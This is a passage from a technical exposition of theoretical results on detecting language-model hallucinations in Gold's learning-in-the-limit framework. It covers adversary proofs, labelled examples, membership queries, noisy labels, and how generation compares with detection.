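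The argument depends on the world in which everything is true. Without that world, the collection is identifiable, as the first section showed, so a detector exists. The adversary's strategy fails because it eventually reveals every number, and the resulting stream doesn't belong to any remaining world on the list.

### Models with many false statements

Detection fails for the all-or-all-but-one collection, where the model makes at most one false statement among infinitely many. Detection can also fail when false statements are common. This happens with another collection, which *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses to review Gold's negative result.

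Their collection consists of arithmetic progressions of integers, some infinite in one direction and some in both. Only two types are needed here, the set of all integers and, for each s, the set {−s, −s + 1, −s + 2, …}. Let G be the set of all integers. If K is one of the sets that start at −s, G contains infinitely many false statements, namely all the integers below −s.

The adversary lists 0, 1, 2, … until the detector reports a hallucination. The detector must eventually do so, because K could be {0, 1, 2, …}. The adversary then shows −1 and resumes counting upward from where it stopped until the detector reports a hallucination again, which it must do because K could be {−1, 0, 1, …}. The adversary repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. In the end the stream contains every integer, so nothing in G is false, yet the detector has reported a hallucination infinitely often.

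Judging whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold is a looser task, but it is also impossible for this collection, at least for thresholds below one half. If the integers are counted in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, …, the share of false statements in G approaches one half when K has a lowest member and is zero when K is the set of all integers. A detector would have to distinguish these cases, and the same stream makes it fail.

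The first section's proof that no learner can succeed without Angluin's condition also adapts to detectors. Let G be a candidate L that has no tell-tale set. The adversary shows members of L until the detector answers that G does not hallucinate. It then enumerates a smaller candidate inside L that contains all the examples so far, until the detector answers that G hallucinates. It then returns to L, starting with the earliest member not yet shown, and repeats the procedure. If every wait ends, the stream enumerates L, and the detector has wrongly reported a hallucination infinitely often. This proves the negative half of the theorem without using a learner.

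### Missing information and undecidability

Karbasi and colleagues ask whether hallucination detection is inherently difficult or will become easier as models improve. For a collection without a detector, a larger model or more computing time doesn't help. Suppose a detector for the all-or-all-but-one collection has seen statements 1 to 1,000. Its input would be the same whether every statement is true or only statement 1,001 is false, so any deterministic detector must give the same verdict in both cases. More computation would let it analyse the thousand examples more thoroughly, but they don't show whether statement 1,001 is true.

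However, uncertainty at every finite step does not make detection impossible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with only two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. They show that no fixed number of examples is sure to be enough for a learner, because an adversary can show any number of even-length strings before the first odd-length one. If G is the set of all strings, the same is true of a detector. But the detector can still succeed in the limit by reporting a hallucination until it sees an odd-length string and "no hallucination" from then on. If no odd-length string ever appears, its original verdict is correct.

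No such policy exists for the all-or-all-but-one collection. If the detector starts by saying that G hallucinates, no finite set of examples can justify changing that verdict, because some number has always not appeared yet. If it instead starts by saying that G does not hallucinate, no finite set of examples can prove that a missing number is false. The adversary can overturn the detector's verdict any number of times here, compared with only once when there are two candidates.

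*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) calls the obstacle "one-sidedness", meaning that the learner keeps receiving true examples but never an explicit correction. The argument assumes that no statement in the stream amounts to a denial of another and that the adversary can choose the order of the examples.

This limit is different from undecidability, though the two are easy to confuse. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly, even though each instance contains everything that determines the answer. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. With the all-or-all-but-one collection, the computation is trivial, because a detector can check whether a number belongs to a candidate by comparing it with the number, if any, that the candidate omits. Even a detector that could look up the answer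 to every halting problem would fail, because none of those answers would show whether a withheld number is false.

The proofs apply to any function from what the detector has seen so far to a verdict, including one that no computer could calculate. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) similarly calls identification "information-theoretically impossible" for simple collections such as the regular languages. Charikar and Pabbaraju write that identification is intractable for such collections "in a strict computability sense" because an adversary can make any algorithm guess wrongly infinitely often. Their phrase could suggest undecidability, but the adversary argument doesn't depend on what a computer can calculate.

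In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove a different result, that hallucination cannot be eliminated. They define hallucination as a disagreement between a computable language model and a computable function that represents the truth. Their result is about whether a model can avoid errors, while the detection theorem takes the model's outputs as given and is about whether an observer can recognise the errors, so neither result implies the other.

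Undecidability can affect detection if we require the detector to be a computer program. Both conversions use only finitely many membership queries and simulated steps at a time, so they turn programs into programs. A program can therefore detect hallucinations for a collection exactly when a program can identify the collection. Identification by a program requires a program that can list the tell-tale sets, as the first section explained, so Charikar and Pabbaraju separate "Angluin's Condition with Enumeration" from "Angluin's Condition with Existence". For collections that meet only the condition with existence, the true examples contain enough information, and a detector with all the tell-tale sets built in would succeed, but no computer program can implement that detector.

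## What labelled false statements add

In the all-or-all-but-one collection, an adversary can defeat every detector by withholding a number, because the detector cannot tell a false statement from a true one that has not appeared yet. Karbasi and colleagues proved that if the stream also contains the false statements, labelled as false, a detector exists for every countable collection.

### Labelled enumerations

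A labelled enumeration is an endless stream of all the statements in the domain, each marked true if it belongs to K and false if it doesn't. Gold called this an "informant" and a stream of only true statements a "text", terms that Li and colleagues still use. The adversary still picks K and the order of the stream, but it must eventually include every false statement. Every label must also be correct, an assumption the next section relaxes.

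Labelling false statements gives the detector a lot of information. The detector cannot make membership queries to K, but a labelled enumeration eventually provides the answer to every such query, in an order the adversary chooses.

The adversary's earlier strategy relied on the possibility that a withheld number might never appear. A labelled enumeration must eventually include that number, so the detector can answer "no hallucination" until it appears, and can keep that answer if the label is "true". A "false" label commits the adversary to the world with that one false statement, so it cannot later return to the world in which every statement is true.

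### Learning by elimination

Gold proved in 1967 that every countable collection is identifiable in the limit from labelled enumerations. At each step, the learner outputs the first candidate on the list that contains every statement labelled true so far and none labelled false. Such a candidate always exists because K is on the list.

In the earlier example of multiples, if K = L₄, the multiples of 4, the stream might begin "12 is true", "9 is false", "6 is false".

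| Step | Label | Candidates that still agree | Learner's guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 is true | L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄, L₆, L₁₂ | L₁ |
| 2 | 9 is false | L₂, L₄, L₆, L₁₂ | L₂ |
| 3 | 6 is false | L₄, L₁₂ | L₄ |

From step 3 onward, the guess is correct and never changes. The learner hasn't ruled out L₁₂, but it doesn't need to, because L₁₂ comes later on the list.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* gives the general proof. Let L_z be the first entry on the list that equals K. Each of the z − 1 earlier entries differs from K on at least one statement, which it either wrongly contains or wrongly lacks. That statement eventually appears with its label, and the learner permanently discards the entry. After finitely many steps, no earlier entry remains and the learner settles on L_z.

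Crossing off refuted candidates failed in the first section because no true example could refute a guess that was too large. An example labelled false can refute such a guess, so the learner doesn't need tell-tale sets.

The same applies to the collection in Gold's negative result, which contains all finite languages and one infinite language. A learner can guess the infinite language until a member of that language is labelled false, then guess the set of all statements labelled true so far. If K is the infinite language, the learner never switches. If K is finite, at least one member of the infinite language is false, so the learner eventually switches, and its guess is correct once it has also seen every member of K.

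The regular languages, which no learner can identify from true examples alone, also become identifiable when labelled false examples are added. According to Lange and colleagues, Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin studied this case intensively and obtained positive results for learning finite automata, the machines that recognise regular languages, from a complete set of labelled examples.

### Detecting hallucinations without learning the language

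Gold's theorem already implies that a detector exists. The previous section showed how to turn a learner into a detector, and the construction works in the same way when the learner receives labelled examples. But Karbasi and colleagues use a simpler rule that makes no attempt to identify K:

- Whenever a statement labelled false arrives, query G about it.
- Answer that G does not hallucinate until one of these statements turns out to be in G. From then on, answer that G hallucinates.

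If everything in G is true, then no statement labelled false is in G, so the detector correctly answers "no hallucination" at every step. If G contains a false statement, that statement appears at some finite step with the label "false". The detector then finds it in G, and every verdict from that step onward is correct.

The rule makes at most one query per step, while the detector built from a learner makes t queries at step t. The rule's only error is to miss a hallucination for a time, but the detector can also raise false alarms. Suppose K and G are both the even numbers, and the list places the multiples of 4 before the even numbers. If the stream begins with 12 and 8, both labelled true, the learner outputs the multiples of 4 at step 2. The detector then finds 2 in G and wrongly reports a hallucination.

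### An error in the first proof

The first version of the preprint by Karbasi and colleagues, from April 2025, stated the theorem correctly, but its proof used a faulty rule. The rule required G to contain every statement labelled true and none labelled false, and it counted any mismatch as a hallucination.

This rule can be wrong even when G contains only true statements, because G may not contain every true statement. The original proof overlooked this. If K is the even numbers and G is the multiples of 4, the label "2 is true" produces a mismatch because 2 is not in G, and the rule wrongly reports a hallucination from then on. The corrected version uses only the false labels.

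The table compares the two rules when K is the even numbers and the labelled numbers arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on:

| Output set G | Does G hallucinate? | Faulty rule reports a hallucination | Corrected rule reports a hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| even numbers | no | never | never |
| multiples of 4 | no | from step 2 (wrong) | never |
| empty set | no | from step 2 (wrong) | never |
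| all numbers | yes | from step 1 | from step 1 |
| multiples of 3 | yes | from step 2 | from step 3 |

For the multiples of 3, the faulty rule reaches the right verdict one step sooner, but for the wrong reason. Its verdict depends on whether the true statement 2 is missing, not on whether the false statement 3 is present.

The faulty rule effectively tests whether G equals K, so it treats omission as hallucination. In the limit, it would pass only a model that can say every true statement and nothing else. A real model that never said anything false would almost certainly still omit some true statements, so the rule would classify it as hallucinating. The other half of the proof was sound, since a false statement in G does produce a mismatch with its label.

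### What the proof does not need

The corrected rule ignores every statement labelled true, so it would work equally well on a stream of false statements alone, as long as every false statement eventually appeared. Similarly, true statements alone are enough to detect omissions. In both cases, the evidence is a single statement on which G and K differ, and the stream is certain to include it.

With only false statements, detection can be possible even when identification is not. One example, which swaps true and false in the all-or-all-but-one collection, is a lottery with infinitely many tickets in which either no ticket wins or exactly one does. Statement n is "ticket n wins", and the stream lists the losing tickets. No learner can identify K in every case, because an adversary can withhold one ticket at a time and prevent it from settling whether there is a winner.

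A detector avoids this problem. Suppose a model's only claim is that ticket 5 wins. The detector answers "no hallucination" until ticket 5 appears among the losers. If it never appears there, ticket 5 is the winner and the answer was always correct.

The previous section's method for turning a detector into a learner fails here because it needs true examples to discard candidates that omit true statements. In the lottery, the candidate in which no ticket wins contains no statements, so the detector never flags it, and seeing losing tickets cannot reveal that it omits a winner. Whether detection and identification are equivalent therefore depends on the kind of examples as well as on the collection.

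The proof doesn't need the collection to be countable either. Karbasi and colleagues state their theorem for countable collections, but their rule doesn't use the list of candidates, so it works even if every subset of the domain is a possible set of truths. No learner can identify that collection when the domain is infinite, even from labelled examples. There are only countably many finite sequences of labelled statements, so a learner has only countably many possible guesses, while an infinite domain has uncountably many subsets, most of which the learner can never name.

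Only the domain has to be countable, because otherwise a stream could not include every statement. A computer program that can query G can also carry out the rule for any collection, without needing a way to list tell-tale sets or check whether a statement belongs to a candidate.

The rule can be this general because it relies entirely on the labels. A detector that assumes nothing about which worlds are possible can't infer anything about one statement from the label on another, so it can't recognise a false statement until that statement is labelled. If a model outputs 48,317 + 90,226 = 138,544, for example, the rule won't flag the sum until someone labels it false, even if it already has labels for a billion other sums.

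### Why only one verdict is final

The rule reports a hallucination only when it has found a statement that the model can produce and that is labelled false. No later example can overturn this proof, so the detector changes its verdict at most once. If the detector is given only true statements, later examples can usually overturn a hallucination report.

"No hallucination" is a weaker claim, meaning only that no statement labelled false so far is in G. If G is infinite, infinitely many of its members are still unlabelled at every step, and any of them could be false given the labels so far. The adversary can delay labelling a false one for any finite number of steps.

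Software testing has the same asymmetry. One failed test proves that a program has a bug, but even a million passed tests don't prove that it will work on the next input.

If G is finite and the detector has a complete list of G's members, "no hallucination" can also become final, because at some step every member has appeared with the label "true". True labels are useful here, although the proof of the theorem doesn't need them. Membership queries alone are not enough, because they never show that the detector has found the last member of G.

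Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false labels reliable detection requires. In their game, no number fixed in advance is always enough if the domain contains infinitely many false statements, because the adversary can show any number of false statements the model never makes before showing one it does. But one false label is enough if it marks one of the model's errors.

### Where the labels have to fall

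In the all-or-all-but-one collection, a single false label is enough to identify K. Let statement n again be "this program gives the correct answer on input n", where the program has at most one bug. If statement 700 is labelled false, all the other statements must be true. The detector can then reach a final verdict by querying G about statement 700. That verdict can be "no hallucination" even for an infinite G, because the detector uses information about the candidates as well as the general rule.

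A labelled enumeration guarantees that this label will arrive if the program has a bug. The guarantee is essential, and a large supply of other statements labelled false cannot replace it. The following example is not in Karbasi and colleagues' work, but it follows from the impossibility of detection from true statements alone.

Suppose the domain also contains the statements "1 is greater than 2", "2 is greater than 3", "3 is greater than 4" and so on, which are false in every candidate world. The model under test outputs none of them. Its only outputs are the numbered statements that the program gives the correct answer on each input, and G contains all of these. Suppose also that the stream contains every true statement about the program, along with each of the added statements, labelled false. If the program has a bug, the stream never includes the false statement about the input on which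 the program fails.

This stream contains infinitely many correctly labelled false statements, but no detector can succeed with it. The added labels are the same in every candidate world, so a detector could have written them itself before the game began. Suppose some detector did succeed with their help. We could then build one that needs only true statements about the program:

1. After each true statement, insert the next of the added statements with the label "false".
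2. Feed the combined stream to the supposed detector.
3. Copy its verdict.

The resulting detector would determine from true statements alone whether this model hallucinates, and the adversary argument in the previous section showed that no detector can do that. The argument here holds for any proportion of statements labelled false, even a thousand for every true one.

This stream does not contradict the positive theorem, because it is not a labelled enumeration. If the program has a bug, the stream omits the one false statement that matters.

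If the output set G contains false statements, the rule of Karbasi and colleagues succeeds exactly when at least one of them appears in the stream with its label. The rule also succeeds if G contains no false statements. Labels on statements outside G make no difference, so it would be enough to label only the model's possible outputs, as long as every one was eventually labelled. A later section covers whether human feedback provides such labels.

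A detector that uses the list of candidates can sometimes do better, because the label on a statement outside G can carry information about a statement inside it. Suppose the domain contains every statement about the program in both English and French, and the model produces only the English versions. If the French version of statement 700 appears with the label "false", the rule queries G about the French sentence, doesn't find it, and keeps its verdict. But the two versions are true in exactly the same candidate worlds, so a detector that uses the list can conclude at once that the English version is also false and that the model hallucinates.

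The label on the French sentence helps because the candidate worlds link that sentence to something the model outputs. The label on "2 is greater than 3" gives the detector no information because that statement has no such link to the program's behaviour. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier also relies on some kind of link, since it has to use labelled sentences to classify unlabelled ones. The positive theorem assumes no links between statements, so it gives no reason to expect that labels on some of a model's errors will reveal the others.

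## Questions, comparisons and unreliable labels

A labelled enumeration gives a correct label for every statement in the domain, which is more than people checking a language model's output could supply. They might answer only a few questions, say which of two answers is better, or make mistakes.

If any kind of feedback lets a learner identify K in the limit, it also lets a detector succeed, because the detector can run the learner and compare G with the language the learner outputs. The other direction of the equivalence, from detection to identification, has to be checked separately for each kind of feedback, since it already failed in the lottery example, where the stream contains only false statements.

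### Asking whether a statement is true

So far, the detector could make membership queries to G and to the candidate languages, but not to K. Charikar and Pabbaraju introduced a version of generation in which the algorithm can also check, at each step, whether a statement of its choice belongs to K.

With such queries, detection is possible for every collection. At step t, the detector queries G about the t-th statement in the domain. If the model can produce that statement, the detector uses another query to check whether it belongs to K. It outputs "no hallucination" until it finds a statement in G that is not in K, and reports a hallucination from then on. If the first such false statement is the m-th statement in the domain, the detector finds it at step m. It needs neither true examples nor the list of candidates.

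The rule resembles the one for labelled enumerations, where an adversary can delay a label for any number of steps. Here the detector chooses the order by asking questions, so the adversary can't delay the answers. The detector also never has to ask about statements that the model doesn't make.

Questions also help learners. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, proved that every countable collection is identifiable with unlimited queries to K. At step t, their learner asks whether the t-th statement is in K, then names the first candidate that agrees with all the examples and answers so far. The number of steps it needs depends on K but not on the order of the examples. If K is L₄, the multiples of 4, the answers for 1, 2 and 3 are "no", which rules out L₁, L₂ and L₃. The learner names L₄ from step 4 onward, whatever the adversary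 shows.

Unlimited queries therefore make both tasks possible for countable collections. As with labelled enumerations, the detector's rule still works for uncountable collections, but a learner may fail.

### A limited number of questions

The detector can ask questions arbitrarily rarely, provided that there is no limit on the total number. If it asks only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it still eventually reaches every member of G. With a fixed limit on the number of questions, however large, it can succeed only for collections where detection is possible without questions.

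Bai and colleagues proved the corresponding result for generation. If an algorithm generates successfully with at most i queries to K, another algorithm can imitate it without any queries. At each step, the second algorithm reruns the first from the beginning on all the examples so far. It answers each of the first algorithm's queries itself, with "yes" if the statement has appeared among the examples and "no" otherwise.

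A "yes" is always correct. If a "no" is wrong, the statement eventually appears and the answer changes to "yes", so the answer to the first query can change at most once. After that answer stops changing, the second query is fixed, and its answer can also change at most once. The same argument applies in turn to the rest of the i queries. From some step onward, every answer is correct and the imitation produces the same output as the original.

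The argument does not depend on the output being a new statement, so it also applies to an algorithm that outputs verdicts. Therefore, if a collection allows detection with at most a fixed number of queries to K, it also allows detection without any queries and must be identifiable from true examples.

The all-or-all-but-one collection shows directly how a limited detector fails. Let G contain all the numbered statements, and let the detector ask as many questions as it likes, as long as the total is finite. The adversary answers "yes" to every question and adapts its earlier strategy:

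1. Show the missing numbers in increasing order, at least one of them, until the detector answers that G does not hallucinate.
2. Withhold the smallest number that it has neither shown nor been asked about. Show the other missing numbers in order until the detector either reports a hallucination or asks about the withheld number.
3. Show the withheld number and return to the first instruction.

As before, the detector fails if any of the adversary's waits never ends. Under the second instruction, the withheld number is then false, but the detector never asked about it, so every "yes" was correct.

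In the remaining case, there are infinitely many rounds and every statement is true. The detector either queried the withheld number in infinitely many rounds, which exceeds any finite total, or raised infinitely many false alarms.

A few questions can still save time. If the only candidates are the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings, asking whether one odd-length string belongs to K is enough to identify K.

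Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, measured such savings for generation from finite collections of infinite languages. They asked how many distinct examples guarantee that a generator is right from then on, for any K and any order of examples. Their basic strategy is to pick two remaining candidates and ask whether a statement that belongs to only one of them is in K. Either answer eliminates at least one candidate, so f questions reduce n candidates to at most n − f, and n − 1 questions leave only K.

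One of their bounds concerns languages that a simple machine can recognise, where the machine has s states and never returns to a state it has left. With an alphabet of c letters and n candidates,

c^(n(s−1)+1)

examples are enough without questions, and f questions replace n by n − f. For two letters, ten candidates and five states, five questions lower the bound from about 2.2 trillion examples to about 2.1 million.

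But sometimes questions barely reduce the number of examples a generator needs. Take an alphabet of n letters, with n at least 4, and let candidate Lᵢ contain the strings in which letter i appears any number of times and every other letter appears exactly once. Any two candidates share exactly the n! strings that use each letter once. A question about one of these shared strings eliminates no candidate, since they all contain it. Any other string belongs to at most one candidate, so the answer "no" eliminates at most that one. After n − 2 such answers, at least two candidates remain, and the adversary can show all n! shared strings before any example that separates them. With ten letters, a generator that has asked eight questions may therefore see 3,628,800 examples and still not know a new string that is safe to produce, even though a ninth question would have revealed K.

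A detector can face the same delay. If G is one of the two remaining candidates, then G hallucinates exactly when K is the other, and strings that belong to both candidates don't show which one K is.

### Pairs with exactly one true statement

A person might notice that two statements contradict each other without knowing which is true. Li and colleagues study a learner that sees only pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, and isn't told which. Every true statement must eventually appear in some pair, but some false statements may never appear. The candidates can't include the empty set or the whole domain, because neither allows a pair with exactly one true statement.

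They proved that a countable collection is identifiable from these pairs exactly when it meets two conditions:

- it meets Angluin's condition;
- any two candidates, neither of which contains the other, share at least one statement and together cover the whole domain.

The multiples, without L₁, meet the first condition but not the second. Neither L₂ nor L₃ contains the other, and the number 1 belongs to neither. The adversary can show pairs such as {2, 3}, {4, 9} and {6, 1}, each with exactly one even number and exactly one multiple of 3. It can cover every member of both languages by pairing numbers that belong only to L₂ with numbers that belong only to L₃, and multiples of 6 with numbers that belong to neither. The stream is then the same whether the target is L₂ or L₃, so no learner can tell which it is. By contrast, this collection is easy to identify from true examples.

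If L₂ and L₃ together covered the domain, the adversary would have no partner for 6. Any partner would have to be false in the real world, so it would be true in the other one. Both members of the pair would then be true in the other world, so the pair would rule that world out.

Detection from pairs is exactly as hard as identification from pairs, because a detector can again be used to build a learner. The learner names the first candidate that agrees with every pair so far and that the detector does not flag for hallucinations. If a candidate contains a false statement, the detector eventually flags it. If a candidate is a proper subset of K, a true statement missing from it eventually appears in a pair. The other statement in that pair is false, so the candidate contains neither, and the learner discards it. The two conditions of Li and colleagues therefore also determine when a detector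 can succeed.

### Errors that pairs can survive

Pairs give less information than true examples when there are no mistakes, but they can be more robust when there are. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with the worlds in which exactly one numbered statement is false. If a stream of supposedly true statements may contain one error, the adversary can show 1, 2, 3 and so on. This stream contains every true statement and one mistake whichever statement is false, so a learner can't use it to identify K. A detector can't succeed either, because a G that contains everything except statement 5 hallucinates unless 5 is the false statement, and the stream is the same in both cases.

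Every correct pair includes the false statement, because each pair must contain one. The learner can therefore count how many pairs omit each statement and pick the one with the lowest count. For example, suppose statement 3 is false and the pairs are {3, 1}, {3, 2}, {1, 4}, {3, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 6}, where {1, 4} is a mistake. The learner picks statement 3, because only one pair omits it and at least four pairs omit any other statement.

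| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs that miss it | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Only wrong pairs can miss statement 3, so the count for statement 3 stops growing after the last wrong pair, while every other count grows forever. The learner therefore succeeds despite any finite number of wrong pairs, without needing to know the number in advance, and so does a detector built from it.

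This advantage depends on the collection. Li and colleagues also construct collections that a learner can identify from true examples with k false statements mixed in, but cannot identify from pairs, even if every pair is correct.

Pairs also fail if the number of wrong ones among the first n can grow without bound, even as slowly as log log n. The adversary can then make any two worlds indistinguishable. It repeats, at almost every step, one pair that is correct in both worlds, and on the rare remaining steps it inserts the pairs needed for one world or the other.

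### Which answer is better

A comparison such as "x is better than y" labels both statements if exactly one of them is true and the true one always counts as better. A detector can then succeed if every false statement that the model makes eventually appears as the worse statement in a comparison. But the worse statements may all be ones such as "2 is greater than 3", which are false in every candidate world. The comparisons then give the detector no information beyond that in the true examples, as with the added labels in the previous section.

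The preferences that developers collect to train chatbots give a weaker guarantee, since both answers in a comparison may be true or both false. Suppose a person ranks three answers as 1, 2, 3 and always places true answers above false ones. The ranking fits four cases: no answer is true, only answer 1 is, answers 1 and 2 are, or all three are. A model whose only output is answer 2 hallucinates in the first two cases but not the last two. Repeating the comparisons doesn't help, because they show the order of the answers but not where the true ones end.

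### When a label may be wrong

Karbasi and colleagues' rule for labelled enumerations depends on every label being correct. If a true statement in G is labelled "false", the rule raises a false alarm and never withdraws it. If the only false statement in G is labelled "true", the rule never reports the hallucination. Karbasi and colleagues left open whether detection remains possible with noisy false labels. One can answer this with a short argument for exact detection when an adversary chooses the errors.

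Suppose two candidate worlds differ only in statement s, which is false in the first and true in the second. Each statement appears once, and at most one label may be wrong. The adversary labels every statement correctly for the first world, so in the second world the same stream contains exactly one mistake, the label "s is false". Suppose also that G contains only s, so the model hallucinates in the first world but not in the second. The detector receives the same labels and the same answers about G in both worlds, so it must fail in at least one of them.

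The possibility of a wrong label is enough to make the detector fail. Every label in the first world is correct, but the detector cannot determine this.

The argument extends to k wrong labels. If two worlds differ in at most 2k statements, the adversary can split these statements into two groups of at most k, then label one group to match the first world and the other to match the second. Whichever world is the true one, the stream contains at most k mistakes. Since the worlds differ, at least one contains a statement that is false in the other. If G is the language of the world containing that statement, the detector fails as before.

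If every two candidates differ in at least 2k + 1 statements, a learner that knows k can succeed by naming the first candidate that conflicts with at most k of the labels so far. The real world, K, never conflicts with more than k labels. Every other candidate differs from K in at least 2k + 1 statements, at most k of which have wrong labels, so it eventually conflicts with at least k + 1 labels and the learner discards it. For countable collections, a difference of at least 2k + 1 statements between every two candidates is therefore necessary and sufficient for both identification and detection. Error-correcting codes use the same minimum distance to correct k errors.

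The multiples pass this test for every k, because any two of the languages differ in infinitely many numbers. The all-or-all-but-one collection fails at k = 1. The regular languages also fail at k = 1, because a regular language stays regular when one string is added or removed. With perfect labels, detection is possible for every countable collection, but if even one label may be wrong, detection is impossible for many of the collections that need labels.

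If at most k labels are wrong, a detector can still solve the looser task of telling a truthful model from one with at least 2k + 1 false statements. It reports a hallucination once more than k members of G have the label "false". A truthful model never triggers this rule, because only wrong labels can mark its statements "false". A model with at least 2k + 1 false statements always does, because at least k + 1 of them receive correct labels. The rule may miss a model with fewer false statements, but it doesn't require the list of candidates.

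Repeated labelling also helps if every statement receives infinitely many labels and only finitely many labels are wrong in total. The detector can then take a majority vote on each statement and report a hallucination when a member of G has more "false" labels than "true" ones. Only finitely many statements have any wrong labels, and the correct labels on each eventually outnumber the wrong ones.

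If each label is independently wrong with a probability of 10 per cent, the detector receives infinitely many wrong labels. However, it can wait until the i-th statement has at least i labels and then use the majority label. The chance that the majority is wrong shrinks so fast as i grows that, with probability 1, only finitely many majority labels are wrong. This method fails if all the labellers share a misconception, because they then give the same wrong label every time.

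Other published results on noise describe how false statements mixed in with the true examples affect generation. Bai and colleagues found that for every i, there is a collection from which an algorithm can generate despite i false statements but not despite i + 1. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) studies stricter forms of generation, in which the number of examples needed can't depend on their order. Under these stricter forms, a single false statement reduces the range of collections that allow generation, and any larger finite number reduces it no further.

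The collections affected in these results are uncountable. For countable ones, Li and Zhang note that Ananth Raman and Vinod Raman had already proved that generation remains possible with any finite number of errors. For finite collections, Butoi and Cotterell show that k errors add at most k times the number of candidates to their bound on the examples needed. Such errors hinder detection more than generation, since the possibility of even one error among the true examples rules out a detector for the worlds with exactly one false statement.

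### Knowing when the answer is right

A detector that succeeds in the limit may never be able to determine that its verdict is final. Mansouri and colleagues study the corresponding problem for generators. Their generator outputs an infinite set of statements at each step. It may certify the set only if every statement is true in every candidate world that fits the evidence so far. To succeed, it must eventually certify a set for every enumeration of every K.

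This is possible from true examples alone exactly when every K in the collection has a finite subset T such that the candidates containing T have infinitely many statements in common. After seeing T, the generator can safely propose all of these common statements.

A collection can meet this condition without being identifiable. One example consists of the patterns made only of variables, over the letters *a* and *b*, where a variable can also stand for the empty string. If *abb* belongs to K, then so do *aabbbb*, *aaabbbbbb* and so on, because repeating every letter the same number of times always gives another string of the same pattern. A generator can therefore certify infinitely many members of K from one non-empty example, but no detector can succeed from true examples because the collection is not identifiable.

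Conversely, a learner can identify K without ever being certain of it. This happens when the candidates are the worlds in which exactly one numbered statement is false. After any finite set of examples, any statement not yet seen could still be the false one, so only those already seen are certain to be true. If the learner can query K, it can ask about statements 1, 2, 3 and so on until it receives a "no", and then it knows K for certain.

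Queries don't always provide certainty, even for collections that are identifiable without them. Mansouri and colleagues prove this with a collection that one can read as a program with at most one bug. For each input j, the domain contains the statements "the program is correct on input j" and "the program fails on input j". If there is no bug, all the correctness statements are true. If the program fails on one input, the failure statement for that input is true instead of the correctness statement.

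A learner can identify this collection from true examples by assuming that there is no bug until a statement of failure appears. Detection is therefore possible too, unlike in the all-or-all-but-one collection, where no true statement reveals the bug. But if the program has no bug, then after any finite number of examples and queries to K, the bug could still be in an input that none of them covered. The learner can be sure only of the finitely many statements of correctness it has already checked, directly or by asking about the corresponding failure, so it can never certify an infinite set, however many queries it makes.

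The same uncertainty affects a detector if the model claims that the program is correct on every input. If there is no bug, a detector that uses questions to check the claims one by one is right from the first step onward, but no finite number of questions can confirm its verdict.

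## Generating true statements compared with detecting false ones

A language model only has to produce statements, which in Gold's setting is much easier than judging them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for every countable collection of infinite languages, an algorithm can learn to generate true statements from true examples alone. Most of these collections allow neither identification nor detection.

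In the generation game, the adversary again picks a target language K and an enumeration of it. At each step, the generator receives the next true statement and outputs a statement not yet among the examples. It succeeds if all its outputs are true from some step onward. It has the same information as Gold's learner. The languages must be infinite because the generator would otherwise run out of new true statements.

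### Why a smaller language is safe

A generator that uses the first candidate not yet refuted can get stuck on one that is too large, as a learner can, and produce false statements forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this by moving to smaller candidates before any example forces it to. They call a candidate critical if it contains every example so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. At step t, the algorithm takes the last critical candidate among L₁, …, Lₜ and outputs its lowest-numbered member that has not yet appeared.

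To see why this works, let L_z be the first entry equal to K. Each earlier candidate that lacks some true statement is ruled out once that statement appears. After finitely many steps, the only earlier candidates left contain all of K, so L_z is critical and stays critical. By definition, any later critical candidate is a subset of L_z. From then on, once t is at least z, the last critical candidate is K or a subset of it, so everything in it is true.

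The multiples show the algorithm at work. Let K be the even numbers, with the same examples as in the earlier table for the detector:

| Step | Example | Last critical candidate | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | all numbers | 1 (false) |
| 2 | 24 | even numbers | 2 |
| 3 | 36 | even numbers | 2 |
| 4 | 60 | even numbers | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | multiples of 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | even numbers | 2 |
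| 7 | 2 | even numbers | 4 |

At step 5 the algorithm works with a language that is too small, but its output is still true. A detector with the same estimate of K would raise a false alarm about a model that outputs the even numbers. The generator can avoid any uncertain statement, while a detector has to judge whatever the model outputs, so an estimate of K that is too small is as much a problem for the detector as one that is too large.

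A computer program can run this algorithm for every countable collection, even though it may be unable to check whether one infinite language contains another. The program compares the candidates only on the first m statements in the domain, and raises m until those statements include an unseen member of the last critical candidate. The output is then one of the statements used in the comparison, which is enough for the proof.

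### A generator that no detector can check

For the all-or-all-but-one collection, a generator can output the next number after the largest seen so far. If every numbered statement is true, it never makes a mistake. If only statement 5 is false, it makes a mistake only while the largest number seen is 4. The adversary can prolong the mistake by repeating the numbers 1 to 4, but once a number above 5 appears, every later output is true.

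In the all-or-all-but-one collection, the examples never guarantee that a new output is true, since any unseen number could be the false one. The proof guarantees only that the generator eventually stops producing false outputs. In some other collections, the examples can guarantee that new outputs are true. If K is an arithmetic progression and the examples include 5 and 8, then 11, 14, 17 and so on must also be true.

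Suppose a developer stops the generator when the largest number seen is m and releases a model that can output every number above m. If the false number is m or less, or if there is none, this model never hallucinates. But its output set is infinite, so the adversary can defeat any detector by withholding numbers above m one at a time. If the developer released a new model after every example, all the models from some step onward would be free of hallucinations, but no detector that sees only true statements could reliably confirm this for any of them.

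Judging the generator's outputs one at a time is easy by comparison. An observer who calls every new output true is right from some step onward, because from that step the generator produces only true statements. The observer knows this from the proof about how the generator works, which does not establish when the mistakes end.

### How many mistakes each task requires

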